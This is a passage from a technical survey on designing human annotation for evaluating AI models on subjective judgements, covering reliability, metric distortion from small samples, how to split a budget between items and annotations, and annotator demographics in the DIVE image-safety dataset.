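The formula fits real data well. Kolling and colleagues found a reliability of 0.72 for the average of eight ratings in the strengthening sentences, exactly what the formula predicts. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on 353 pairs of words that people rated for similarity of meaning. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared the averages from one set with those from the other. Reliability rose from 0.574 with one rating to 0.940 with 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They also accurately predicted the reliability for each number of ratings from just two ratings per pair, so a pilot with two ratings per item is enough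 to plan the full collection.

Reliability also limits a model's measured performance. Even a perfect model's correlation with the average ratings is expected to be only √R, where R is the reliability of those averages. For the strengthening sentences, the expected correlation is 0.85 with eight ratings and would be 0.70 with three.

The formula assumes that new annotators resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applied it to a panel of five AI judges from different companies, and treated the result as an upper bound because the judges were not interchangeable. The formula also applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

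Finally, reliability depends on which items are in the dataset. If the strengthening sentences had been more alike, with half the between-item variance, the same people would have needed to give 26 ratings per item instead of 13 to reach a reliability of 0.8. But the precision of one item's average depends only on the within-item variance V_w and the number of ratings K, since its standard error is √(V_w/K). For example, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 items, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 28 ratings, the standard error is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the item's ratings.

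### How small samples distort scores

When researchers compare a model with a few annotations per item, sampling error makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose people split exactly 50/50 on an item and a perfect model predicts 50/50. Five annotators can't split evenly, so the total variation distance between the model's prediction and their votes is 0.1 for a 3–2 vote, 0.3 for a 4–1 vote and 0.5 for a 5–0 vote. Weighted by how often these votes occur, the average distance is 0.19, although the true distance is 0.

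| Annotations (K) | Average total variation | Average Brier score | Average entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.100 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| True value | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sample entropy is too low on average because most samples are more lopsided than the population. A common approximate correction adds (M − 1)/(2K ln 2) bits, where M is the number of labels and K is the number of annotations. With five yes-or-no annotations, it adds 0.14 bits, which raises the average from 0.83 to 0.98. But it also adds 0.14 bits to an item on which everyone agrees.

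Total variation can even give the wrong model a better score. Suppose 90% of people would call an image harmful. With five annotations, a perfect model that answers 90% has an average distance of 0.118, while an overconfident model that answers 100% averages 0.100. The overconfident model scores better because all five annotators usually agree. With 20 annotations, the perfect model's average distance falls to 0.05, and it scores better than the overconfident one.

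Small samples also lower entropy correlation. Kohli drew small samples from the 100 annotations of each ChaosNLI item and correlated the entropy of each sample with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three annotations, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. A model that predicted the 100-annotation entropies perfectly would therefore score 0.44 on a test set with three annotations per item. The corresponding correlations on one of the DICES datasets were 0.40, 0.71 and 0.86.

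The size of the reference sample probably also explains part of why Kohli's scores were worse against 20 held-out annotators than against the full reference. For models trained on label distributions, KL divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171 and entropy correlation fell from 0.643 to 0.577.

### Correcting the Brier score

For the Brier score, researchers can calculate the distortion and subtract it. The expected score on one item is

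E[Σ(q − h)²] = Σ(q − p)² + Σ p(1 − p)/K

The first part is the model's real error, and the second is the sampling variance of the human shares. The true shares p are unknown, but Σ h(1 − h)/(K − 1) has the same average as the second part. The corrected score is therefore

Σ(q − h)² − Σ h(1 − h)/(K − 1)

Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) proved in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* that this correction is unbiased. They developed it for medical images, where experts may disagree on the diagnosis. They tested it on artificial yes-or-no data with a model that predicted the true share for every item. The uncorrected score was well above 0, while the corrected score was close to 0 even with two annotations per item.

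For the split image, the correction is (0.24 + 0.24) / 4, or 0.12. Subtracting it lowers the error of Model A, which predicted 100/0, from 0.32 to 0.20. Model B, which predicted 55/45, goes from 0.005 to −0.115. A true squared error can't be negative, so the corrected score is useful only when averaged over many items.

The correction is the same for every model on a given item, so it does not change which model scores better, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* points out. It is most useful for comparing scores between datasets with different numbers of annotations, or for judging how close a model is to perfect. It requires at least two annotations per item. It removes the average distortion but not the random variation, so a small test set can still give a misleading result.

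The correction also doesn't help when annotators share a mistake, because it estimates how far the model is from what the population of annotators would say. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that adding more items generally doesn't remove the bias from shared mistakes, and that adjusting a model's confidence to match the annotators can worsen its calibration against the true labels.

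### How many annotations a model needs to learn from

The calculations so far concern what people can learn about one item from its annotations. A model trains on thousands of items, so it may learn from them even if each item's label distribution is quite inaccurate. Kohli tested this in May 2026 with the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, which together have 3,113 items. The study used 2,179 items for training, 467 to decide when to stop training and 467 for testing.

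For each training item, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 annotations at random, or used all of them, and trained a small language model on the resulting distributions. Kohli repeated the training 25 times for each sample size, combining five random starting points for the model with five random draws of annotations. The table shows each sample size's improvement over a model trained on majority labels, as a percentage of the improvement with all 100 annotations.

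| Annotations per training item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

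KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotations per item, while entropy correlation levels off between 20 and 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few annotations estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the shares of the less common labels, and small samples often miss those labels completely.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. KL divergence passed 90% of the improvement at 10 annotations for three of the five starting points and at 20 for the other two. Entropy correlation passed 90% at 20 annotations for two and at 50 for the other three. The gap between the two metrics is more robust. With three annotations, it was 30 percentage points in the main experiment, 32 with a different language model, and 28 on DICES safety ratings. Kohli calls the DICES result exploratory because the dataset differs from ChaosNLI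 in many ways, including having two labels instead of three.

A simple adjustment can replace some of the annotations. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three labels before calculating the shares, so that no label had a share of zero. With 10 annotations per item, this achieved 99% of the possible improvement in KL divergence and 87% in entropy correlation, though the gain in entropy correlation over unadjusted votes was not statistically significant. Adding a whole vote to each label made both metrics worse when there were only three annotations.

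Methods that infer one true label did not help estimate how ratings are distributed. Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is, to samples of the DICES ratings. With 10 annotations per item on the larger dataset, its estimates had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.093 from the full set of ratings, compared with 0.014 for plain vote shares. The method gave low reliability to annotators who called a conversation safe, and gave most conversations a probability of being unsafe close to 1.

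Kohli's thresholds apply to training data, so they don't show that 10 annotations per item are enough for a test set. The study evaluated every model against distributions based on 100 annotations per item, and also used 100 per item to decide when to stop training. Random errors in the training distributions partly cancel out over 2,179 items, but a test set with 10 annotations per item would still have the distortions described above.

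The thresholds also come from unusual items, since the ChaosNLI researchers chose these parts of the dataset for disagreement. When nearly everyone agrees on an item, its label distribution is close to its majority label, and Kohli notes that paying for many annotations may then be a waste. A larger K could therefore help less on an ordinary dataset.

The study also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show how to divide a budget between items and annotations. Other experiments on ChaosNLI suggest that the best split depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 5, 10 or 20 labels per item while keeping the total number of labels the same, and saw no difference. Gruber and colleagues used the votes to estimate how people's labels tend to vary for items in a given underlying class. They could recover these patterns reasonably well from a few items with many labels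 each, but not from many items with only a few labels each.

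## For a fixed budget, is it better to add items or annotations per item?

An evaluation usually reports an average over many items, such as the average harmfulness of the images a model generates. Annotating a new item adds more information about such an average than adding another annotation to an item that already has one. More annotations per item can still be better if items are expensive, or if the metric requires an accurate label distribution for each item.

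### The variance of an average score

Suppose N items each receive K annotations, and a different person gives each one. A researcher averages the K annotations of each item and then averages the N results. Those results vary because the items truly differ, which contributes the between-item variance V_b, and because K people are only a sample, which contributes V_w / K. Averaging over N items divides the sum by N:

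Variance = V_b / N + V_w / (N × K)

Adding items reduces both terms, but adding annotations per item reduces only the second.

If items are free and the budget covers T annotations, then N = T / K, and the variance becomes (K × V_b + V_w) / T. This is lowest at K = 1, however much people disagree, because V_w / T is the same for every K. For example, a single rating of the strengthening sentences in SCRIBE had a reliability of 0.24, so the within-item variance was 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17 times the between-item variance. With that ratio, the average from five annotations for each of 2,000 items has 96% more variance than the average from one annotation for each of 10,000 items.

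### When items cost money

Items are rarely free. Someone may have to write a prompt, generate an image or video from it, and check that the result is usable. If an item costs c and an annotation costs a, a budget of B pays for N = B / (c + K × a) items. Putting this into the variance formula gives

Variance = (V_b + V_w / K) × (c + K × a) / B

Raising K makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger. The product is lowest when

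K = √( (c / a) × (V_w / V_b) )

Suppose the budget is $10,000, an item costs $4, an annotation costs $0.50, and the variance ratio is again 3.17. The best K is √(8 × 3.17), or about 5, so the budget covers 1,538 items.

| Annotations per item (K) | Items (N) | Total annotations | Extra variance compared with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 77% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 22% |
| 3 | 1,818 | 5,454 | 7% |
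| 5 | 1,538 | 7,690 | – |
| 8 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,111 | 11,110 | 12% |
| 25 | 606 | 15,150 | 75% |

Setting K to 1 or 25 gives roughly 75% more variance than K = 5, which makes the margin of error about a third wider. Matching the precision of K = 5 would cost about $17,500 with either value. Any K from 3 to 8 is nearly as good as 5, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough to choose K.

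Medical researchers face the same choice between recruiting more people and measuring each person more often. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* cites a rule of the same form. In its example, where a subject costs 60 units and a measurement costs 10, the rule gives 3.74 measurements per subject. The paper calculates a total cost of 12,180 units with one measurement per subject, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

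The budget B does not appear in the rule, so a researcher whose budget doubles should buy twice as many items and keep K the same. Because K must be a whole number, going from K to K + 1 annotations per item is worthwhile only if (c / a) × (V_w / V_b) is greater than K × (K + 1), so K = 1 is best whenever that product is below 2. If items in the example cost $0.10 instead of $4, the product would be 0.63 and single annotations would be best. If they cost $40, the best K would be 16.

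The pilot used to predict reliability, with two annotations per item, also gives the variance ratio. V_w is half the average squared difference between the two annotations, and V_b is the variance of the items' averages minus V_w / 2.

To compare two models on the same items, a researcher can apply the formula to the difference between the models' scores on each item. V_b then measures how much the true gap between the models varies from item to item. It is small if one model is slightly better on every item, and large if each model is better on different items.

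The formula assumes that K affects only the random error in an item's score, not its expected value. This holds for averages but not for majority labels, which match the population's majority more often as K grows, or for total variation, which is too high on average when K is small.

### Single labels for comparing classifiers

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied whether to add items or annotations per item when test labels are decided by majority vote. In their setting, two classifiers answer yes or no, and every item has one correct label. Each annotator independently gives the correct label with a probability above one half. The researcher collects an odd number of annotations per item and picks the classifier that matches more of the majority labels. The budget is a fixed number of annotations, and new items don't count against it. Dorner and Hardt prove that if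 the budget is large enough, collecting one annotation per item (K = 1) gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

Suppose, for example, that one classifier is right on 80% of items, the other on 70%, and an annotator on 80%, with all errors independent. Only items on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison. With one annotation per item, only the better classifier matches the test label on 22% of items, and only the worse one does on 16%. The better classifier therefore leads by 6 points instead of the true 10, because annotators' mistakes multiply the gap by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

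With three annotations per item, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and the expected lead grows by about a third, to 7.9 points. But the same budget covers a third as many items, which increases the random error in the measured lead by 73%. The table gives approximate results for 300 annotations.

| Annotations per item | Items | Correct test labels | Chance of picking the better classifier |
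|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 100 | 90% | 89% |
| 5 | 60 | 94% | 85% |

Less accurate annotators don't change the answer. If an annotator is right with probability t, three annotations per item increase the expected lead by a factor of 1 + 2t(1 − t), which is never more than 1.5, but the random error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

This comparison is only suggestive, because it does not give the exact probability of a wrong choice. For the proof, Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly rare outcomes become rarer as a sample grows. Let x be the share of items on which only the better classifier matches the test label, y the share on which only the worse one does, and z the share on which they give the same answer. For large N, the probability of a wrong choice shrinks roughly as

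(2√(xy) + z)^N

In the example, 1,000 more annotations multiply this probability by about 0.008 with K = 1 and by about 0.06 with K = 3.

The theorem applies to budgets above some unspecified size. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and one label per item was consistently best. They conjecture that the same holds for any budget. The proof covers only yes-or-no labels, and they leave open whether the result extends to more than two categories or to adaptive schemes, such as collecting a third annotation only when the first two differ.

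### What the theorem assumes

This theorem defines the correct label as the majority view of the whole population of annotators, so it can apply to subjective items. However, it treats an image on which people split 51/49 as having a correct label, just like one on which everyone agrees. A model gets no credit for reporting the split accurately.

Dorner and Hardt's analysis allows classifiers to make mistakes on the same items as annotators, provided that annotators' errors don't favour the worse classifier. Annotators must be at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. A similar condition applies to how much annotators' accuracy varies within each group of items. Dorner and Hardt consider violations unusual, and give the example of a worse classifier trained on part of the test set.

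Violations may be more common with subjective data. Suppose model A alone gives the majority answer on ten images where people split 60/40, and model B alone does so on five images where everyone agrees. The models give the same answers on all other images, so A matches the majority view more often. With one annotation per image, A's expected gain on the disputed images is only 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points, while B gains 5 points on the clear ones. B is therefore expected to score higher, and a larger test set with the same mix of images would make this wrong result more certain. With 21 annotations per image, the majority vote is right on 83% of the disputed images, and A's expected gain rises to 6.5 points, which is more than B's 5.

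Dorner and Hardt give two other exceptions. One is when a researcher needs a model's exact accuracy and not only its rank. In the earlier example, the classifier that is right on 80% of items would match only 68% of single labels, because annotators are often wrong. The other is when items are expensive. At $4 an item and $0.50 an annotation, $1,350 pays for 300 items with one annotation each or 245 items with three. Three annotations per item are then the better choice, with about a 98% chance of picking the better classifier, compared with 95% for one.

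Two experiments with real annotations also favour more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Only three ratings per document were available for that comparison, so it does not cover many ratings per document. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few annotators' votes predict others' votes in three emotion datasets. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the budget across more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. The paper does not present this as a universal rule.

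### Simulations that favour more annotations per item

Homan and colleagues and Pandita and colleagues reach a different conclusion for metrics that compare a model with the spread of human responses. The two papers have the same four authors and use similar simulations. Homan and colleagues simulate numerical ratings, and Pandita and colleagues simulate categories. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a statistical distribution to a real dataset, to describe how items differ and how much people disagree about each one.
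2. Create N artificial items from this distribution. Each has its own average and standard deviation, or its own share of people choosing each label.
3. For each item, draw K human annotations and K answers from model A. Both come from the same distribution, so A is a perfect model of the annotators.
4. Draw K answers from model B after changing the distribution by an amount that depends on a setting called ε. For numerical ratings, the change moves each item's average by a random amount between −ε and ε.
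5. Score both models against the human annotations and record the difference.
6. Mix the two models' answers and repeat the scoring, to find out how large a difference chance alone produces. The p-value is the share of these chance differences that are at least as large as the recorded one.
7. Repeat the simulation many times, usually 10,000 in Homan and colleagues' case, and try other values of N and K.

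Model A is better by construction, so a good design should give a p-value close to 0. Both papers report the smallest total N × K that brings the p-value below 0.05, and the K that gives the lowest p-value at that total.

Homan and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, which mostly contain judgements of offensive or hateful text. The table shows the smallest sufficient totals for ε = 0.1. Mean absolute error compares the average model response with the average human response. "Wins" is the share of items on which model A's average is closer to the human average than model B's is.

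| Dataset | Mean absolute error | Wins | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity comments | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Amazon product ratings | 4,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| MultiDomain (offensive tweets) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
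| Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The best number of annotations per item was 100 for every dataset and metric in the table except MHS, where it was 5 for wins and 10 for the other two metrics. For the other datasets, the best number might be higher than 100, since that is the largest value in the paper's tables. With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 annotations per item to reach significance on mean absolute error.

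They don't explain the MHS exception, but their fitted distributions suggest that it arises because people disagree less in that dataset. In the simulated MHS data, ratings of the same item typically have a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with about 0.2 or more in the other datasets, so even a few annotations give an accurate average.

Pandita and colleagues used four sources: the toxicity comments, the DICES safety ratings, D3code (an international dataset on offensiveness), and job-related tweets labeled for several questions. They tested totals from 100 to 50,000. The table shows the best K for ε = 0.3, with the smallest sufficient total in brackets.

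| Dataset (number of labels) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) | 1 (2,500) | 200 (1,000) |
| DICES (3) | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) | 20 (1,000) | 300 (1,000) |
| D3code (2) | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) | 60 (2,500) | 100 (1,000) |
| JobsQ1 (5) | 1 (250) | 40 (250) | 1 (250) | 1 (250) |
| JobsQ3 (12) | 100 (500) | 240 (250) | 80 (500) | 500 (500) |

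When the metric is accuracy, one or two annotations per item work best in four of the five cases. For total variation, the best number is 40 to 240 per item, and the total needed is never more than 1,000 annotations.

JobsQ3, which asks about events such as changing jobs, is the exception for accuracy, probably because of its number of labels. In simulations where one label was more common than the others, the best K for accuracy rose from 1 with two labels to 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With twelve labels, a small group of annotators will often fail to identify the most common answer.

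The results for wins are inconsistent and don't support a general rule. Homan and colleagues conclude that more items are better for this metric, because a small change in a model's score on an item usually doesn't change which model wins. But in their own table, the best K for wins is 100 on six of the seven datasets when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.2, it ranges from 1 to 50 and is lower than the best K for mean absolute error on five datasets. Pandita and colleagues' values range from 1 to 80.

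The best K also depends on whether the goal is a low p-value or a narrow confidence interval. For total variation, Pandita and colleagues found the narrowest intervals with K between 1 and 8, while the lowest p-values required a K of at least 40. As K grows, the measured difference between the models generally gets larger and its confidence interval gets wider. The p-value can still fall if the difference grows faster than the uncertainty. For accuracy and wins, the narrowest intervals on all five datasets came from K = 1, but for KL divergence they came from K = 80 or 100.

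### How far the simulations apply to real evaluations

Korn and Welty summarise the findings as favouring more items for accuracy, more annotators for the range of opinion, and a budget of around 1,000 annotations. The budget required depends on how different the models are. For mean absolute error on the toxicity data, Homan and colleagues needed 500 annotations with a disturbance of ε = 0.2, 2,000 with ε = 0.1 and 10,000 with ε = 0.05. Halving ε raised the total four- or fivefold, so comparing two closely matched models could take far more than 1,000 annotations.

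The best designs also contain very few items. A total of 1,000 annotations with K = 120 leaves eight toxicity comments, and a total of 250 with K = 240 leaves one tweet. This is enough in the simulation because the disturbance affects every item in much the same way, so almost any item shows that model B is worse. In the variance formula, the true gap between the models varies little from item to item, so a small N increases the variance much less than it otherwise would. A real model might handle most prompts well and fail on a few topics, and a test with eight items would probably miss those failures.

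K is also the number of answers each model gives. When K = 1, the simulation compares one model answer with one annotation, so even a perfect model's answer often fails to match the annotation. Raising K improves the estimates of both the human and the model distributions, which is appropriate for models that researchers evaluate by repeated sampling. If a model states its probabilities or always gives the same answer, more annotations improve only the estimate of the human distribution. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not cover models that output probabilities.

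Accuracy results also depend on how many model answers and annotations are sampled per item. Suppose 70% of people call an image harmful, model A says "harmful" 70% of the time, and model B does so 60% of the time. With one answer and one annotation, A matches the annotator 58% of the time and B 54%. With hundreds of each, the most common answer is "harmful" for the people and both models, so both models score 100%. In Pandita and colleagues' simulations of the toxicity data with a total of 2,500 annotations, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with K = 1 but in only 41% with K = 100. Many of the remaining runs at K = 100 may have been ties, since each had only 25 items.

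Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item and differ in how often that answer matches the majority view. Their theorem and the simulations therefore both favour one label per item for accuracy, but for partly different reasons.

With total variation as the metric in the same simulations, model A had the better score in 86% of runs with K = 1, 77% with K = 10 and 87% with K = 250. The better model was therefore identified much more often with K = 250 than with K = 10, but hardly more often than with K = 1. The p-values do not show this pattern because they also depend on how far apart the scores are.

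The simulations treat all annotations as anonymous and independent, but in practice the same people usually label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real annotations instead of fitting distributions, and found that tracking who gave each annotation increased the budget needed. Even without this tracking, the best number of annotations per item (K) for accuracy was 1 for the toxicity comments but 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code, with totals of 5,000 and 10,000 annotations respectively for DICES and D3code. The preference for one or two annotations per item when measuring accuracy therefore depends on how researchers set up the simulation. Model B in this study was still a copy of model A with random changes to some answers.

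Nobody has confirmed the recommendations by collecting new data. Pandita and colleagues explain that this would require several datasets with more annotations than needed, which was beyond their laboratory's budget. A cheaper test would be to score two real models that differ in known ways on random subsets of a dataset such as ChaosNLI, varying N and K while keeping the total number of annotations the same. This would replace the artificial noise with real differences between models, although it could not test K above 100.

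### Why the results differ

Dorner and Hardt ask which model agrees more often with the majority view, whereas the simulations favour many annotations per item (large K) mainly when the metric measures how well a model reproduces the range of views. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a study of AI judges, also notes that the best allocation depends on the objective.

Even for label distributions, though, large K is not always necessary. It depends on whether the errors in a small sample cancel out over many items. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two models state for a label, and h the share of annotators who chose it. The difference between the models' Brier scores on one item is

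Σ(q₂ − h)² − Σ(q₁ − h)² = Σ(q₂² − q₁²) − 2 Σ h(q₂ − q₁)

The h² terms cancel, which removes the distortion from small samples. The two-stage variance formula therefore applies, and K = 1 is best if items are free. The same is true of KL divergence when both models give some probability to every label.

Total variation uses absolute differences, which don't cancel in this way. The table adds the Brier score to the earlier example of images that 90% of people would call harmful. A perfect model predicts 90% for these images, and an overconfident model predicts 100%.

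| Annotations per item | Total variation: perfect | Total variation: overconfident | Brier: perfect | Brier: overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.029 |

When K is small, the overconfident model scores better than the perfect model on total variation, and adding items only makes this wrong ranking more certain. On the Brier score, the perfect model is better by 0.02 in every row. A researcher with a small K can therefore still rank models by how well they predict human disagreement, provided that the models output probabilities and the metric is suitable.

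This also helps explain why KL divergence favoured such large values of K in the simulations. The simulations estimated the models' probabilities from only K answers, so a label that a model happened not to produce could appear to have a probability of zero. A model that outputs its probabilities directly does not have this problem.

Single annotations still can't show which items people dispute. They also can't show how close a model is to perfect, because the correction to the Brier score needs at least two annotations per item. Gruber and colleagues estimated how people's labels tend to vary, and their results were unstable with 1,000 items and five labels each. When they used the same total of 5,000 labels on 50 items, with 100 labels each, the estimates still varied but were close to the full-data results on average.

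Dorner and Hardt accept that several annotations per item help researchers understand disagreement. They recommend collecting them for a small sample when designing a benchmark, using the results to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and then collecting one label per item for the full test set.

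## Who should the annotators be, and how many different people are needed?

Twenty annotations per item (K = 20) can come from the same 20 people, who each judge every item (R = 20), or from 600 people who each judge a few items (R = 600). If both groups are random samples of the same population, they are equally informative about any one item, but the larger group tends to give a more accurate average over items. If the 20 people are stricter than the population, they are too strict on every item, and having them judge more items doesn't correct the average. Among 600 people, strict and lenient annotators are more likely to balance out.

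### How annotators add to the error of an average score

The formula for dividing a budget between items and annotations assumed that a different person gave each annotation. When people judge several items each, the within-item variance V_w has two parts. V_a is the variance in how strict annotators are on average, and V_e is everything else. If everyone judges the same number of items, then

Variance = V_b / N + V_a / R + V_e / (N × K)

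Adding items reduces the first and last terms but not V_a / R. Suppose annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale, so V_a is 0.25. Even with unlimited items, the standard error would be √(0.25 / 5), or 0.22, with five annotators and 0.05 with 100. The table gives the total standard error for K = 5, V_b = 1 and V_e = 0.75.

| Different annotators (R) | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
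|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 600 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

With five annotators, adding 99,000 items barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 5,000 annotations among 100 people instead of five cuts it by almost three-quarters. Annotators and items contribute equally to the error when R = N × V_a / V_b, which is 250 people for 1,000 items in this example. With more people than that, adding items helps more than adding people.

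Real differences in strictness can be larger. Three speakers rated emoji summaries of Bangla sentences, and the standard deviation between their individual average ratings was about 0.76. An average score from three such people would have a standard error of about 0.44 from the choice of raters alone.

Much of this error disappears when the same people judge both models. Each person's strictness raises or lowers both models' averages by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference. The remaining error arises because people see different-sized gaps between the models. For example, one annotator may be unusually sensitive to violence, which only one of the models tends to produce. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 between annotators, it contributes an error of 0.09 with five people and 0.02 with 100. If a separate group of 100 people judges each model, differences in strictness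 don't cancel, and the error from annotators is about 0.07.

With yes-or-no labels, the cancellation is only partial, because someone who calls nearly every image harmful will report almost no difference between the models.

People also use rating scales differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that some annotators use only the ends of a scale, while others' ratings cluster around certain scores. Subtracting each person's average rating does not correct for this. They instead measure whether an annotator gives higher scores to items that are more likely to be violations, and whether the scores separate violations from other items. They determine what counts as a violation from either a set of guidelines or the other annotators' ratings. They suggest using these measures to select annotators, though this too could remove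 minority views.

### Whose judgements the labels represent

A label distribution describes a particular population. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B would call an image harmful. The overall share is 50% if the population is split equally between the groups, and 74% if 90% of it belongs to A. Both figures are correct, so a claim such as "60% of people call this image harmful" is incomplete unless the researcher says which people. Collecting more annotations from the wrong population makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error from sampling the wrong people.

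The researcher therefore has to name the population, such as the users of a product or the adults of a country, and then sample from it. A random sample is best but rarely available, since most annotators are volunteers on crowdsourcing platforms. Quotas can set the mix of ages or ethnic groups, but they can't make the volunteers typical of their groups in other ways.

### The DIVE dataset

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset designed to show how different groups judge the safety of generated images. Its 1,000 prompt-image pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people wrote harmless-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful images.

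Each pair already had six judgements, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from annotators trained in safety policy. Rastogi and colleagues chose the pairs on which these judgements were most divided, up to a limit for each combination of topic and type of harm. They selected 450 pairs for bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence. Pairs with two to four "unsafe" judgements make up 53% of DIVE, compared with 17% of the original collection. For another 37% of DIVE, only the submitter had called the pair unsafe.

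DIVE has 637 annotators in 30 groups, defined by two genders, three age brackets and five ethnicities. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and nearly every group judged nearly every pair. Removing low-quality annotators left 31,980 responses, or about 32 per pair. Annotators rated how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it, both from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24.

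To compare groups, they used the group association index, which Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GRASP*. It is

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Agreement within the group is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with outsiders is measured with a version of alpha that only compares members with outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher value means that they share a distinct view.

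To test whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculate the index each time. Each person's annotations stay together, so the test does not count 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent opinions.

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
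| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.04* |
| Gen X and older (44+) | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Millennial (28–43) | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.05* |
| Gen Z (18–27) | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.12** |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.06* |

One asterisk marks a statistically significant index, and two mark one that stays significant after correction for the number of tests.

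The largest gap in average ratings of harm to self was between Black and White annotators, at 0.43 points. Even so, a Black annotator's rating was higher than a White annotator's only 57% of the time, counting ties as half. By the same measure, a woman's rating was higher than a man's 55% of the time. Gaps were smaller when annotators estimated how harmful others would find the image.

Rastogi and colleagues also report a significant difference by age, but Gen Z annotators gave higher ratings than the oldest group only 50.3% of the time, and the two groups' averages differ by 0.01. If annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5, sampling about 212 people per age group would alone give this gap a standard error of 0.05. The age difference could therefore easily be due to chance. Under the same assumption, the gap between Black and White annotators is about seven times its standard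 error.

Some groups defined by a combination of characteristics were more distinctive. The index was 1.39 for Black Gen Z annotators and 1.30 for Black millennials, and both remained significant after correction. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that annotators in such groups agree more with each other than those in broad groups do, but five of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity had an index below 1, and the oldest Latinx and East Asian groups were at 0.83.

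A simulation tested how the choice of annotators could change a safety evaluation that uses only five annotations per pair:

1. Draw five ratings from one group and five from everyone else.
2. Average each set of five and call the pair unsafe if the average is above a threshold.
3. Repeat this 100 times for every pair.
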